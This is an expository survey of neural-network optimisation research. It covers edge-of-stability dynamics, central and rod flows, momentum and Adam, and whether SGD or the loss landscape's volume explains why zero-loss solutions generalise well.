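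Classical convergence proofs assume that the sharpness stays below $2/\eta$. In 2021 Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that neural networks routinely violate this assumption, even in full-batch training, where every step uses all the examples. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) describe a typical run in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*. They trained a vision transformer, a network that classifies images, on part of CIFAR-10 with $\eta = 0.01$, which puts the threshold at 200. The sharpness rose for about 2,900 steps until it passed 200. The weights then oscillated along the top eigenvector with growing amplitude, and the loss went up. But training didn't diverge. The sharpness dropped below 200 and the oscillations shrank. For the rest of the run the sharpness hovered around 200, while the loss fluctuated from step to step but fell over longer stretches.

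The 2021 paper named this regime the edge of stability. The initial rise is called progressive sharpening and still has no general explanation.

### From sharpness to the kernel

In Petersen and Zech's decomposition, the Hessian of the squared loss is a matrix with the same non-zero eigenvalues as $K/m$, plus a term proportional to the errors. When the network fits the data, that term vanishes, so the sharpness at a fit is

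$$S = \frac{\lambda_{\max}(K)}{m}.$$

Gradient descent can therefore settle there only if $\lambda_{\max}(K) < 2m/\eta$.

The same limit on the step size applies to the residual. While the outputs respond linearly to a step, the residual follows $r_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta K/m)\, r_t$, so each step multiplies the part of the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $1 - \eta\lambda/m$. A large top eigenvalue requires a small step size, which slows learning along the other eigenvectors. At the largest stable step size, the slowest part of the error needs roughly $\lambda_{\max}/2\lambda_{\min}$ steps to shrink by a factor of $e$.

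The threshold allows much larger step sizes than the convergence proofs for wide networks do. In Du and colleagues' scaling, no diagonal entry of $K$ exceeds 1, so $\lambda_{\max}(K)$ is at most $m$ and the threshold allows any step size below 2. Their proof required steps of order $\lambda_0/m$. Near a fit, the sharpness can rise severalfold only if the kernel's largest eigenvalue grows too. The kernel hardly changes in lazy training, so their networks could not show much progressive sharpening.

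Limiting the kernel's largest eigenvalue does not keep the smallest above zero. On the three data points where Boursier and Flammarion's networks fail, the kernel ends with eigenvalues 4.2, 1.13 and 0. The errors are not zero, but their contributions to the Hessian cancel, so the sharpness is $4.2/3 = 1.4$. The two-unit network that fits the same points exactly, with each unit's incoming and outgoing weights equal in size, has eigenvalues 4.09, 2.86 and 0.88, and a sharpness of 1.36. Gradient descent is stable at both networks for any step size below 1.43, so the stability threshold hardly distinguishes a network whose units have all aligned from one that fits the data.

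### Equal minima, different sharpness

The toy loss $\frac12(xy-1)^2$ has minima wherever $xy = 1$, all with zero loss. Its kernel is the single number $x^2 + y^2$, which at each minimum is also the sharpness. The sharpness of the minima ranges from 2 at $(1,1)$ to arbitrarily large values, and gradient descent with step size $\eta$ can settle only at minima where $x^2 + y^2 < 2/\eta$.

Gradient flow from $(3, 0.1)$ conserves $x^2 - y^2$ and ends at a minimum with sharpness 9.21. Gradient descent with $\eta = 0.2$ has a threshold of 10 and could settle there. With $\eta = 0.25$ the threshold is 8, so it has to end somewhere else. Finite steps allow this because they do not conserve $x^2 - y^2$ exactly. If $e = xy - 1$ is the current error, one step changes the difference to

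$$x_{t+1}^2 - y_{t+1}^2 = (1 - \eta^2 e^2)\,(x_t^2 - y_t^2).$$

As long as $\eta|e|$ is below 1, every step with a non-zero error brings the two weights closer in size, and larger errors bring them closer faster. The table shows gradient descent starting from $(3, 0.1)$ with $\eta = 0.25$.

| Step | $xy$ | Loss | $x^2 - y^2$ | $K = x^2 + y^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.245 | 8.99 | 9.01 |
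| 1 | 1.89 | 0.392 | 8.71 | 9.50 |
| 2 | −0.12 | 0.633 | 8.29 | 8.29 |
| 3 | 2.20 | 0.716 | 7.63 | 8.81 |
| 4 | −0.24 | 0.770 | 6.95 | 6.97 |
| 5 | 1.90 | 0.402 | 6.28 | 7.34 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.213 | 5.96 | 6.00 |
| 8 | 0.81 | 0.018 | 5.76 | 5.99 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.001 | 5.75 | 6.05 |

The product $xy$ jumps back and forth across 1, and the loss triples at first. These swings also move the weights along the valley towards flatter minima. By step 3, the minimum that gradient flow would reach from the current point has a sharpness of 7.89, just under the threshold. The loss peaks one step later and then falls quickly, and the weights settle at about $(2.43, 0.41)$, where the sharpness is 6.08. With $\eta = 0.2$, the swings shrink from the start, the loss falls at every step, and the sharpness ends at about 8.7.

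A longer step leads to a different solution on the same landscape. It also weakens the lower bound $K \ge |x^2 - y^2|$, because $|x^2 - y^2|$ drops to 5.75 here, while gradient flow would have kept it at 8.99.

### Why the swings stop growing

Damian, Nichani and Lee explained the general mechanism in 2023 and called it self-stabilisation. Suppose the weights swing about a central point $\bar w$ and are currently at $\bar w + a u$, where $u$ is the top eigenvector of the Hessian. A Taylor expansion of the gradient gives

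$$\nabla L(\bar w + a u) \approx \nabla L(\bar w) + a S u + \tfrac12 a^2\, \nabla S(\bar w).$$

The first term is the ordinary downhill slope. The second drives the swing, and it cancels over time because $a$ keeps changing sign. The third contains $a^2$, so it has the same sign on both sides of the valley and its effect accumulates. Each step therefore includes a small step of gradient descent on the sharpness. When the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$, the swings grow until the third term is large enough to bring the sharpness back down. In the toy loss, the drift along the valley at the threshold agrees with this formula to leading order.

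In the toy run, the sharpness ended well below the threshold because nothing raised it after the loss reached zero. In a network that is still learning, progressive sharpening raises it again, and the cycle repeats.

The explanation needs a third-order expansion, while classical analyses of gradient descent stop at second order. Damian and his co-authors also proved that, under certain conditions and with one unstable direction, gradient descent at the edge of stability approximately follows a path confined to the region where the sharpness is at most $2/\eta$. Several directions often become unstable together, and their swings interact in ways that are hard to follow step by step.

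### The central flow

Cohen and colleagues avoided following the individual swings by modelling their average. With one unstable direction, averaging the expansion above removes the second term and leaves

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla L(w) + \tfrac12 \sigma^2\, \nabla S(w)\right],$$

where one unit of time is one step and $\sigma^2$ is the average of $a^2$. They call this the central flow. To find $\sigma^2$ they use an observation: the sharpness stops rising at $2/\eta$. Setting $dS/dt = 0$ then leaves only one possible value,

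$$\sigma^2 = \frac{-2\,\nabla S \cdot \nabla L}{\|\nabla S\|^2}.$$

The swings are large when moving downhill raises the sharpness quickly, because they cancel that rise. When the sharpness is below the threshold, $\sigma^2$ is zero and the central flow is ordinary gradient flow.

When several directions are unstable, a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ replaces $\sigma^2$, and the second term becomes $\frac12\nabla\langle H(w), \Sigma\rangle$, half the gradient of a weighted sum of the Hessian's entries, with the matching entries of $\Sigma$ as weights. Three conditions determine $\Sigma$. It has no negative eigenvalues, it acts only on Hessian eigenvectors with eigenvalue $2/\eta$, and it keeps those Hessian eigenvalues from rising further.

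The central flow is also gradient flow confined to the region where the sharpness is at most $2/\eta$. When it reaches the boundary, it moves along it. A larger step size therefore moves the weights faster and shrinks the region in which they can move. The loss along the central flow never rises. The actual iterates lie on the walls of the valley, so their average loss is higher than the loss along the central flow by about $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/\eta$.

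Cohen and colleagues tested the central flow on six networks: a convolutional network, a ResNet, a vision transformer, an LSTM, a sequence transformer and a Mamba model. The first three classified images from CIFAR-10, and the others learned to sort sequences. In the vision transformer run, a second eigenvalue reached the threshold at about step 3,600 and a third did so later. Gradient descent stayed close to the central flow throughout but kept moving farther from gradient flow. The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the variance of the swings along each of the three directions.

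In *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, Regis and Chewi (2026) compared the central flow with gradient flow on three networks with 30,000 to 157,000 weights, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images using the squared loss. They started the flows shortly before the sharpness reached the threshold and ran them for up to 3,000 steps after it did. The central flow stayed more than ten times closer to the centre of the iterates than gradient flow did. In a longer run, the central flow's error grew about tenfold when a second eigenvalue reached the threshold and about twofold when a third did, but the central flow remained more than ten times as accurate as gradient flow.

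The central flow approximates gradient descent less accurately when the step size is larger, when the gradient spikes suddenly, and when the loss is cross-entropy, the usual choice for classification. Its accuracy also declines as the activation function changes from a smooth one towards the ReLU, so the ReLU networks of the earlier sections are among the less favourable cases. The derivation of the central flow is informal, and there is no theorem on when gradient descent stays close to it.

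### A function with the step size built in

The loss $L$ does not contain the step size, so its critical points cannot show which minima are too sharp. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, introduced a function that can. The edge coupling takes two settings of the weights, $w$ and $w'$:

$$\mathcal A_\eta(w, w') = L(w) + L(w') - \frac{\|w' - w\|^2}{2\eta}.$$

Setting its two partial gradients to zero gives

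$$w' = w - \eta\nabla L(w), \qquad w = w' - \eta \nabla L(w').$$

The first equation means that one step of gradient descent leads from $w$ to $w'$, and the second means that the next step leads back. The critical points are therefore exactly the fixed points of gradient descent ($w = w'$) and the cycles in which it alternates between two points.

The second derivatives show which of these are stable. In terms of the midpoint $\bar w$ and half the difference, $\delta = (w - w')/2$, half the edge coupling is

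$$\Psi(\bar w, \delta) = \tfrac12\big[L(\bar w + \delta) + L(\bar w - \delta)\big] - \frac1\eta \|\delta\|^2.$$

At a minimum of $L$ with $\delta = 0$, the matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$ with respect to $\delta$ is $H - \frac2\eta I$. If the sharpness is below $2/\eta$, the point is a maximum in $\delta$. If the sharpness is above $2/\eta$, $\Psi$ curves upwards along the top eigenvector, and small swings grow. At the end point of gradient flow in the toy problem, the largest eigenvalue of this matrix is $9.21 - 10 = -0.79$ for $\eta = 0.2$ and $9.21 - 8 = 1.21$ for $\eta = 0.25$. We can therefore use a landscape analysis to identify the minima where gradient descent can settle, provided that the function includes the step size.

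The edge coupling also reveals outcomes that do not correspond to critical points of $L$. Since no minimum of the toy loss has a sharpness below 2, none is stable for $\eta > 1$. When $x = y$, one step of gradient descent takes $x$ to $(1+\eta)x - \eta x^3$. *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) finds that, for $\eta > 1$, this map has a two-step cycle whose points have sum $\sqrt{1 + 3/\eta}$ and product $1/\eta$. For $\eta = 1.1$, the weights alternate between $(0.81, 0.81)$ and $(1.12, 1.12)$. For two-layer linear networks, Litman proved that such cycles branch off continuously from a minimum as the step size passes $1/\sigma_1$, where $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value of the target, regardless of the network's width. *Variational Structure at the Edge of Stability* (2026) notes that changing the step size moves the cycles but not the fixed points.

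In the toy problem, the two-step cycle becomes unstable at $\eta = \sqrt5 - 1 \approx 1.24$, where its period doubles to give a four-step cycle. The edge coupling is a function of only two successive settings, so cycles longer than two steps are not among its critical points.

A more important limit is that its critical points still do not determine the path. In the run with $\eta = 0.25$, the weights swung back and forth, but there was no two-step cycle near them, because every step with a nonzero error shrinks $x^2 - y^2$ and a cycle would have to restore it. The weights then settled at a sharpness of 6.08. Every minimum with a sharpness below 8 was stable, so one had to follow the steps to find which minimum the weights would reach. Litman likewise notes that networks at the edge of stability only nearly repeat themselves every two steps.

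### Must the sharpness reach the threshold?

Litman also offers a reason why training ends up near $2/\eta$. Let $d_k$ be the $k$-th step and $c_k$ a weighted average of the curvature along it. Then

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \|d_k\|^2 \left(\frac2\eta - c_k\right) = 2\big(L(w_0) - L(w_K)\big),$$

where $K$ here counts steps. The identity is exact. The right-hand side cannot exceed twice the initial loss if the loss is never negative. So if the sum of the squared step lengths grows without limit, and the loss stays bounded, the average curvature along the steps, weighted by squared length, must tend to $2/\eta$. By the mean value theorem, each $c_k$ is the actual curvature at some point along its step, so the sharpness at that point is at least $c_k$. In four runs with different step sizes, each 4,000 steps long, Litman found that the weighted average did approach $2/\eta$.

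The identity explains why long-lasting swings require a curvature near $2/\eta$, but it does not explain progressive sharpening, which brings networks to that curvature. The paper goes too far when it presents the identity as an explanation of why training is forced to the threshold from any start. If a run converges, the squared lengths of its steps can have a small sum, and the identity then barely constrains the weighted average. In the toy problem with $\eta = 0.25$, the weighted average is 7.86, close to the threshold of 8. With $\eta = 0.01$, it is about 9, far below the threshold of 200, and training converges without difficulty.

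### Rod flow and the three time scales

The central flow describes only the average path. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Rod Flow*, proposed a model that keeps track of the swings as well. They treat two successive settings of the weights as the ends of a rod and follow its midpoint and its extent, which can both change smoothly even when the weights jump from side to side. On the one-dimensional loss $\frac12 Sx^2 - \frac14 Qx^4$ with $Q > 0$, whose curvature falls away from the centre, the model settles into swings between

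$$x = \pm\sqrt{\frac{S - 2/\eta}{Q}}$$

when $S > 2/\eta$. This is exactly the two-step cycle of gradient descent.

*Edge Flow* (2026), which proposes a rival model, shows that the first version let the sharpness rise far past the threshold, as gradient flow does. Regis and Chewi later traced the problem to how they had measured the extent of the swings. Successive weights differ partly because they swing and partly because they drift downhill, and the original measure combined the two. The model failed when both were of similar size, as they are when the swings begin.

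Their new version starts from the edge coupling. The midpoint descends on $\Psi$ and the half-difference ascends:

$$\frac{d\bar w}{dt} = -\eta\, \nabla_{\bar w} \Psi, \qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt} = \eta\, \nabla_\delta \Psi.$$

The first equation moves the midpoint along the average of the gradients at the two ends. The second shrinks the rod in flat directions and lengthens it in directions sharper than $2/\eta$. This uses the landscape idea more fully than listing critical points does, because the function's slopes now describe the path.

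Before the threshold, $\delta$ decays exponentially in the model, so it takes too long to grow again afterwards. In a real run, rounding errors keep the swings from shrinking below about $10^{-8}$. Regis and Chewi impose a similar minimum on $\delta$, which corrects the model's timing. In their tests, rod flow stayed three to four times closer to gradient descent than the next-best model on two of the three networks. On the third, a vision transformer, the distances from gradient descent were within a factor of two of one another for all the models designed for the edge of stability, and the central flow was slightly closer than the rest.

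The two flows differ in how much they average. Berthier identified three time scales in 2026. The weights change sides at every step, the size of the swings adjusts over many steps, and the centre drifts more slowly still. For small swings of size $a$ in one direction, rod flow reduces to

$$\frac{da}{dt} = (\eta S - 2)\,a, \qquad \frac{dS}{dt} = -\eta\, \nabla S\cdot\nabla L - \frac{\eta}{2}\, a^2 \|\nabla S\|^2.$$

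These equations have the same form as the predator-prey equations. When the sharpness $S$ exceeds $2/\eta$, the amplitude $a$ of the oscillations grows, which in turn reduces the sharpness. As long as the gradients hardly change, $a$ and $S$ follow a closed loop. Over one loop, $S$ averages $2/\eta$ and $a^2$ averages the $\sigma^2$ of the central flow. Rod flow averages only over the jumps from side to side, while the central flow also averages over the loop. The model therefore gives the same $\sigma^2$ that Cohen and colleagues obtained by assuming that the sharpness stays at $2/\eta$, but it does not need that assumption.

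With several unstable directions, the oscillation can still lie along only one at a time, so it turns between them. Regis and Chewi averaged its covariance over increasingly long windows in a run with two unstable directions. Over 250 steps, the averaged covariance scored 1.67 on a measure of spread that equals 1 for a single direction and 2 for an equal split between two. The central flow's covariance scored 1.70, and the two matrices also agreed closely in direction.

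### Momentum and Adam

Many optimisers add momentum, which means that they step along a running average of past gradients. If each update keeps a fraction $\beta$ of the old average and adds $1-\beta$ times the new gradient, the threshold rises to

$$\frac{2(1+\beta)}{\eta(1-\beta)},$$

or $38/\eta$ for the common value $\beta = 0.9$. Averaging helps because successive gradients along a swing point in opposite directions and largely cancel. In *Variational Structure at the Edge of Stability*, Regis extended the edge coupling to momentum by adding the running averages to its arguments. Regis and Chewi then derived both flows from the result.

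Adam also divides each weight's step by a measure of its recent gradients. The threshold of $38/\eta$ then applies to the Hessian after the same rescaling. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) presented an earlier version of rod flow for this case. That version had to start after the swings had become steady, and the paper demonstrated it on a fully connected network only with momentum up to 0.8. The new version works at Adam's usual settings and can start before training reaches the threshold. On two networks, rod flow stayed about 20 to 30 times closer to the iterates than the corresponding smooth flow, which leaves out the swings. On the convolutional network, it stayed about six times closer. The central flow's error was 10% to 40% larger than rod flow's.

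### How much carries over to minibatches

All these tests used the full training set at every step. In ordinary training with small random batches, the sharpness usually stops rising before it reaches $2/\eta$, as Cohen, Kaur and colleagues saw in 2021. *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (Beneventano, 2023) proposes an explanation for the usual variant of SGD, which shuffles the data and uses each example once per pass. Because the batches within a pass do not overlap, they are not independent. On average, a pass therefore acts like the same number of gradient descent steps plus an extra step that reduces a penalty on how much the gradients differ between examples.

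Beneventano proved that this additional step becomes larger than all the ordinary steps of the pass once the sharpness exceeds

$$\frac1\eta + \frac{b}{\eta} \times (\text{a positive quantity}),$$

where $b$ is the batch size. The proof requires at least two large Hessian eigenvalues and some gradient noise along their eigenvectors. Beyond this point SGD may leave the path of gradient descent, and it does so earlier when the batches are smaller. With large enough batches the point would lie above $2/\eta$, so the ordinary edge of stability would come first. The theorem shows where the paths are likely to separate, without predicting the sharpness at which SGD then levels off.

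The central flow may not have a minibatch version. Cohen and colleagues point out that random batches push training towards lower curvature more strongly than full-batch swings do, but that SGD may not fluctuate around a single smooth curve. They suggest that a flow might still predict the loss or the network's outputs even if it can't predict the weights. Their analysis also treats the loss as a black box, so it doesn't show how the units change when the sharpness falls. A two-layer network could lower the top eigenvalue of its kernel by shrinking the weights, by rebalancing its layers as in the toy problem, or by spreading its units over more directions, and only the last would make the units more diverse.

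## Solutions with equal loss that differ on new data

The step size is one of several choices that affect which minimum training reaches, even among minima that fit the training examples perfectly. These minima can differ greatly on new inputs. Theorems about bad local minima don't distinguish between them, because every solution with zero loss is a global minimum.

Solutions with equal loss can differ on new data even in a linear model with two weights. Let $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, and suppose the only training example has input $(1, 0)$ and target 1. The loss is zero whenever $w_1 = 1$, whatever the value of $w_2$. Because the loss does not depend on $w_2$, gradient descent leaves $w_2$ at its starting value. If the true rule is $y = x_1$, a run that starts with $w_2 = 0$ learns the true rule, while a run that starts with $w_2 = 10$ learns a model whose output on $(0, 1)$ is wrong by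 10. The tangent kernel equals 1 in both runs, so the training error falls equally fast.

A training method's implicit bias is its tendency to reach some zero-loss solutions and not others. In this example the bias depends entirely on the starting point, but it doesn't always. Soudry and others proved in 2018 that if a linear classifier can separate two classes, gradient descent on the logistic loss tends, from any starting point, towards the boundary with the largest margin, meaning the one furthest from the nearest training example.

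No comparable theorem covers the deep networks used in practice, which usually do well on new data. One explanation is the implicit bias of SGD. The other is that good solutions fill most of the zero-loss region of the landscape, so almost any method that fits the data will find one.

### A starting point chosen to do harm

In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) looked for initial weights from which SGD fits the training set but does badly on new images. They made several copies of each training image, set a random subset of the pixels in each copy to zero, and gave every copy a random label. They trained a network on these copies with plain SGD until it memorised them, then continued training it on the original images with the correct labels. The first stage does not use the correct labels, so it requires no knowledge of the loss minimised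 in the second.

ResNet18, a convolutional network, reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 from both kinds of start. Its test accuracy was 84.8% from the random start and 56.0% from the harmful one. On CIFAR-100, the harmful start lowered test accuracy by as much as 40 percentage points. The drop was larger with more copies of each image.

SGD changed the memorising network much less than it changed a randomly initialised one. Liu and colleagues measured the distance between the starting and final weights, divided by the length of the final weight vector. It was 0.21 from the harmful start and 0.95 from a random start.

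They then added three common techniques to the second stage: momentum, data augmentation (training on randomly cropped and flipped images) and a weight penalty (adding the squared length of the weights to the loss). The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Added to plain SGD | Random start | Harmful start |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 84.8 | 56.0 |
| augmentation | 93.4 | 89.4 |
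| weight penalty | 87.4 | 83.2 |
| momentum | 89.2 | 89.0 |
| all three | 95.3 | 95.3 |

Augmentation and the weight penalty change the loss, and therefore the landscape. Momentum leaves both unchanged yet closes almost the whole gap by itself, so the update rule matters separately from the landscape. Momentum may work here by lengthening the steps, since the experiments used PyTorch, where the usual setting of 0.9 makes the effective step about ten times as long. The experiments did not test longer steps without momentum, though the paper notes that unusually large steps might also escape a harmful starting point.

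With all three techniques, the distance from the harmful start rose to 12.4. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that SGD travels far from the bad region. But they divide the distance by the length of the final weights, so a value of 12.4 means that the starting weights were at least 11 times as long as the final ones. The figure mostly reflects how much the weights shrank. They did not measure the tangent kernel or the diversity of the units, so it is unclear why the memorising network is such a poor starting point.

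### SGD and a quasi-Newton method

In *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, Yu and Morozov (2026) compared two optimisers from ordinary random starts, a less extreme case than a deliberately harmful start. They trained four small networks on MNIST: a fully connected network, a convolutional one, a recurrent one and an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input. One optimiser was SGD with batches of 64 images. The other was L-BFGS, a quasi-Newton method that estimates the curvature from past gradients and adjusts its direction accordingly. They ran L-BFGS on the full training set and searched along each direction for the best step size.

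For each network and optimiser, they trained from 75 random starts and kept the 48 runs with the lowest training loss. From each run they saved the weights at the lowest training loss and at the lowest test loss. They then picked 300 random pairs of solutions within each set and looked for a low-loss path between the two solutions in each pair. Each path was a straight line plus ten sine terms, with coefficients chosen to reduce the total loss along the path. The barrier is the highest loss on the path.

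The barriers between SGD solutions were lower than those between L-BFGS solutions in every network except the autoencoder. The L-BFGS solutions also had larger weights and were further apart. Yu and Morozov conclude that SGD finds broad, connected valleys, while L-BFGS finds deeper, more isolated minima that do worse on new data.

L-BFGS reached a considerably lower training loss than SGD, so this experiment doesn't compare solutions with equal loss. At the lowest test loss in each run, the two optimisers did about equally well on test data. L-BFGS fell behind only when it continued past that point, and its test loss then rose sharply in all the networks except the autoencoder. The two methods also differ in batch size, step size and use of curvature, so the experiment can't show which of these differences matters.

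The barriers also don't seem to measure how well a solution generalises. Continuing L-BFGS past the best test loss raised the barriers in only two of the four networks, although three of the four overfitted. Part of the difference between the optimisers may come from the size of the weights. The three classifiers used the cross-entropy loss, which is higher when a network is more confident in its mistakes, and larger weights tend to increase confidence. The autoencoder, the one exception, used squared error.

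### Drawing weights at random

An earlier experiment suggested that the choice of optimiser was less important. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2020) compared 13 methods of training one image classifier, including L-BFGS and two that do not follow the gradient. All 13 produced classifiers that did far better on new data than a linear model, which suggests that much of this advantage comes from the shape of the loss.

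In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues took this idea further with a method that doesn't use gradients. Guess and Check draws every weight uniformly between $-1$ and $1$ and discards the network unless it classifies every training example correctly. The researchers used LeNet, a small convolutional network with over 10,000 weights, on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 2 to 32 training examples. LeNet can fit the training examples and still misclassify all 10,000 test images. Yet the networks that Guess and Check found did much better on test images than linear models, and about as well as networks trained with SGD to a similar loss.

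The volume hypothesis is one explanation for why SGD tends to find solutions that do well on new data when others with the same training loss do badly. According to the hypothesis, if we drew weights at random from some distribution, such as the one used to initialise the network, and kept only those that fit the training data, most of the resulting networks would also do well on new data. The architecture would then account for most of the success, and SGD would only have to find a typical solution.

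Chiang and colleagues compared only networks in the same range of normalised loss. They normalised the weights before computing the loss because a ReLU network that already classifies everything correctly can lower its loss just by scaling up its weights. Without grouping networks by loss, they say, SGD would do much better than Guess and Check, which mostly finds solutions with higher losses. They also tried two other gradient-free searches on larger training sets and found similar accuracy, but they do not count this as direct support for the hypothesis because these methods improve a solution step by step.

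### Width and depth

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the comparison had put SGD at a disadvantage. Weights between $-1$ and $1$ are large for this network, so its outputs are large. By the time it classifies every example correctly, the loss is close to zero, the gradient almost vanishes, and SGD stops improving.

They repeated the experiment with 2,000 networks and 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. From the original starting distribution, SGD reached an average test accuracy of 83.6%, against 82.8% for Guess and Check. With a standard initialisation, which uses smaller weights, SGD reached 96.3%. The smaller weights did not help Guess and Check, because multiplying a whole layer by a positive number leaves every classification unchanged. They also started SGD from solutions found by Guess and Check, and it almost always reached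 a better one.

Peleg and Hein tested whether SGD did better only because it kept lowering the loss after it had fitted the examples. They stopped SGD after one pass through the data, when its normalised losses were similar to those of Guess and Check. Within the same range of loss, SGD still had higher test accuracy.

To separate the effect of SGD from that of the architecture, they varied the size of the network. If changing the size has a similar effect under both SGD and Guess and Check, the architecture is the likely cause, but if it affects only SGD, the training method must contribute. They tested LeNet, a fully connected network and a small ResNet, with up to 32 training examples.

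Greater width improved SGD in every case but left Guess and Check mostly unchanged, and it didn't change the chance that a random network fits the data. The benefit of width therefore came from SGD, which found solutions with larger margins in wider networks. The measured effect of width on Guess and Check depends on how one normalises the loss. Chiang and colleagues had reported that width helps, but Peleg and Hein found the opposite trend with a normalisation based on how sharply the output changes with the input.

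Guess and Check generalized worse in deeper networks, and SGD generalized either worse or equally well. The researchers attribute this to the architecture, since deeper networks with random weights represent more complex functions. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, and they expect it to help both methods when there is enough data.

### Why sampling stops at a few dozen examples

The cost of Guess and Check follows from a simple product. Let $a_i$ be the share of networks that classify example $i$ correctly, among those that already fit the first $i-1$ examples. The chance that a random network fits all $m$ examples is

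$$P(\text{fit}) = a_1 a_2 \cdots a_m.$$

With two classes and pure guessing, every factor is $\frac12$, so fitting 32 examples takes about four billion draws. Real networks need fewer draws because $a_i$ is, on average, the test accuracy of Guess and Check with $i-1$ training examples, which is above $\frac12$. But even if every factor were 0.7, fitting 600 examples would take about $10^{93}$ draws.

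For language models, the probabilities are far smaller still. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) studied Pythia 31M, a small language model. They estimated a one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ chance that randomly drawn weights would lie near the trained ones and give almost the same predictions. That is the chance of finding one particular solution. The chance of finding any equally good model is higher, but nobody could run the experiment of drawing weights at random until one turned up.

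Networks trained on 16 examples from two classes are far from normal use, so the success that Chiang and colleagues report and the failure that Peleg and Hein report may not carry over to larger data sets. The product also implies that, for a given number of examples, sampling takes the least compute on tasks where random networks that fit the training data already do well on new data. This creates a selection effect, because the tasks that can be tested tend to be those that favour the volume hypothesis.

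### Estimates for larger training sets

Physicists can estimate how rare a state is without waiting for it to turn up by chance. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) applies one of their methods, the Wang–Landau algorithm, to networks whose weights are each $1$ or $-1$. The algorithm moves through weight space by flipping a few weights at a time and keeps a running estimate of how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. It favours moves towards combinations it currently estimates to be rare. Once it visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are approximately right.

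They applied this to three convolutional networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, using MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. The training sets had 30, 300 or 600 examples in ten classes. Among the networks that fit the training set, test accuracy was tightly concentrated around one value, so randomly sampling one of these networks would almost always give about that accuracy. The advantage of gradient training over this value generally shrank as the training set grew. Pakman and colleagues suggest that this reconciles Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang and others, who used simulated molecular dynamics on larger data sets. In many of the models Yang and others studied, typical low-loss solutions did at least as well as those found by SGD, though in one example the effect disappeared when the network was wide enough.

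A shrinking gap is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the accuracies of any two methods that learn the task will converge as they approach the maximum, whether or not one method samples by volume. Binary weights also have no adjustable scale, so these networks can't be used to test the effect of initial scale, which made a large difference in Peleg and Hein's experiments. Even 600 examples are only 1% of MNIST's training set.

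Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, estimated the volume around individual solutions of ordinary networks from how far they could move in each of 500 random directions before the training loss exceeded a threshold, usually 0.1. They trained some networks on the normal data plus extra images with wrong labels. These networks also fit the normal data, but do badly on new images. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the solutions these networks reached nearly always had much smaller volumes than those that ordinary training found, as the volume hypothesis predicts.

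They then took networks trained on a large data set and measured their volumes in the loss landscape of a small subset. These networks also fit the subset, and they do far better on new images than networks trained on the subset alone, but their volumes were smaller. Good solutions therefore exist in the subset's landscape but are rare. Adding data shrinks nearly all the volumes, and those of mediocre solutions shrink faster. Volume can therefore help explain why a small data set usually leads to a mediocre network and why training avoids the very worst ones.

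Fan and colleagues found exceptions when they trained networks to separate two spirals or do arithmetic modulo 97. Some of the solutions that training found had smaller volumes than solutions from larger data sets. The hypothesis could still be true if there are many of these small solutions, because the method measures only the region around one solution at a time. The estimates are also rough. In 10,000 dimensions, increasing the radius by 1% multiplies the volume by about $10^{43}$, so a few long directions dominate the result.

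### What theorems say about typical solutions

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved that typical solutions do well if a much smaller network could explain the data. Let the large ReLU network have $N$ layers of $n$ units, and suppose that a network with $N_0$ layers of $n_0$ units produces the targets. They draw the weights uniformly from all settings within fixed bounds that fit the $m$ training examples to a given precision. With high probability, the share of new inputs on which the result is off by more than that precision is at most of order

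$$\frac{n_0 N_0\, n N}{m},$$

up to logarithmic factors.

The proof compares the volume of weight space filled by good networks with the volume filled by bad networks that fit the training examples. Copying the small network inside the large one takes $n_0$ units in each layer, and each has about $n$ incoming weights that must be close to the right values. The weights into the other units are free. If each constrained weight must lie within a fraction $1/q$ of its range, the good networks fill at least $q^{-n_0 n N}$ of the weight space. A network that is wrong on a share $\epsilon$ of inputs fits all $m$ examples with probability at most $e^{-\epsilon m}$. Bad networks are therefore a small minority of those that fit the examples once $\epsilon m$ is well above $n_0 n N \log q$. The factor $N_0$ enters through $\log q$, because deeper networks are generally more sensitive to small changes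 in their weights.

For $n_0 = 10$, $n = 1{,}000$ and $N = 10$, this constrains about 100,000 weights out of 10 million. The bound still gets worse with width, though more slowly than the number of weights grows, and it does not cover SGD. Madhow and Wang note that their sampling method is not feasible to run.

In other models, random sampling with Guess and Check fails as width grows. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied the recovery of a low-rank matrix from a limited number of measurements, each a weighted sum of its entries. The network is a product of weight matrices, with or without an activation function between them. They proved that if the activation function is odd, such as tanh, or if there is none, Guess and Check does no better than chance as the width goes to infinity. The entries of the product become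 independent Gaussian variables, so fitting the measurements gives no information about the rest of the matrix. But gradient descent from small weights provably recovers the matrix with high probability when there are two linear layers and the measurements are suitable. This was the first proof that gradient descent can beat random sampling.

Depth has the opposite effect in their model. A product of many random matrices is close to a matrix of rank one, because its largest singular value outgrows the others. If the target has rank one, Guess and Check therefore finds almost perfect solutions in deep linear networks. Alexander and colleagues confirmed both trends in experiments with 5-by-5 matrices and 15 measurements.

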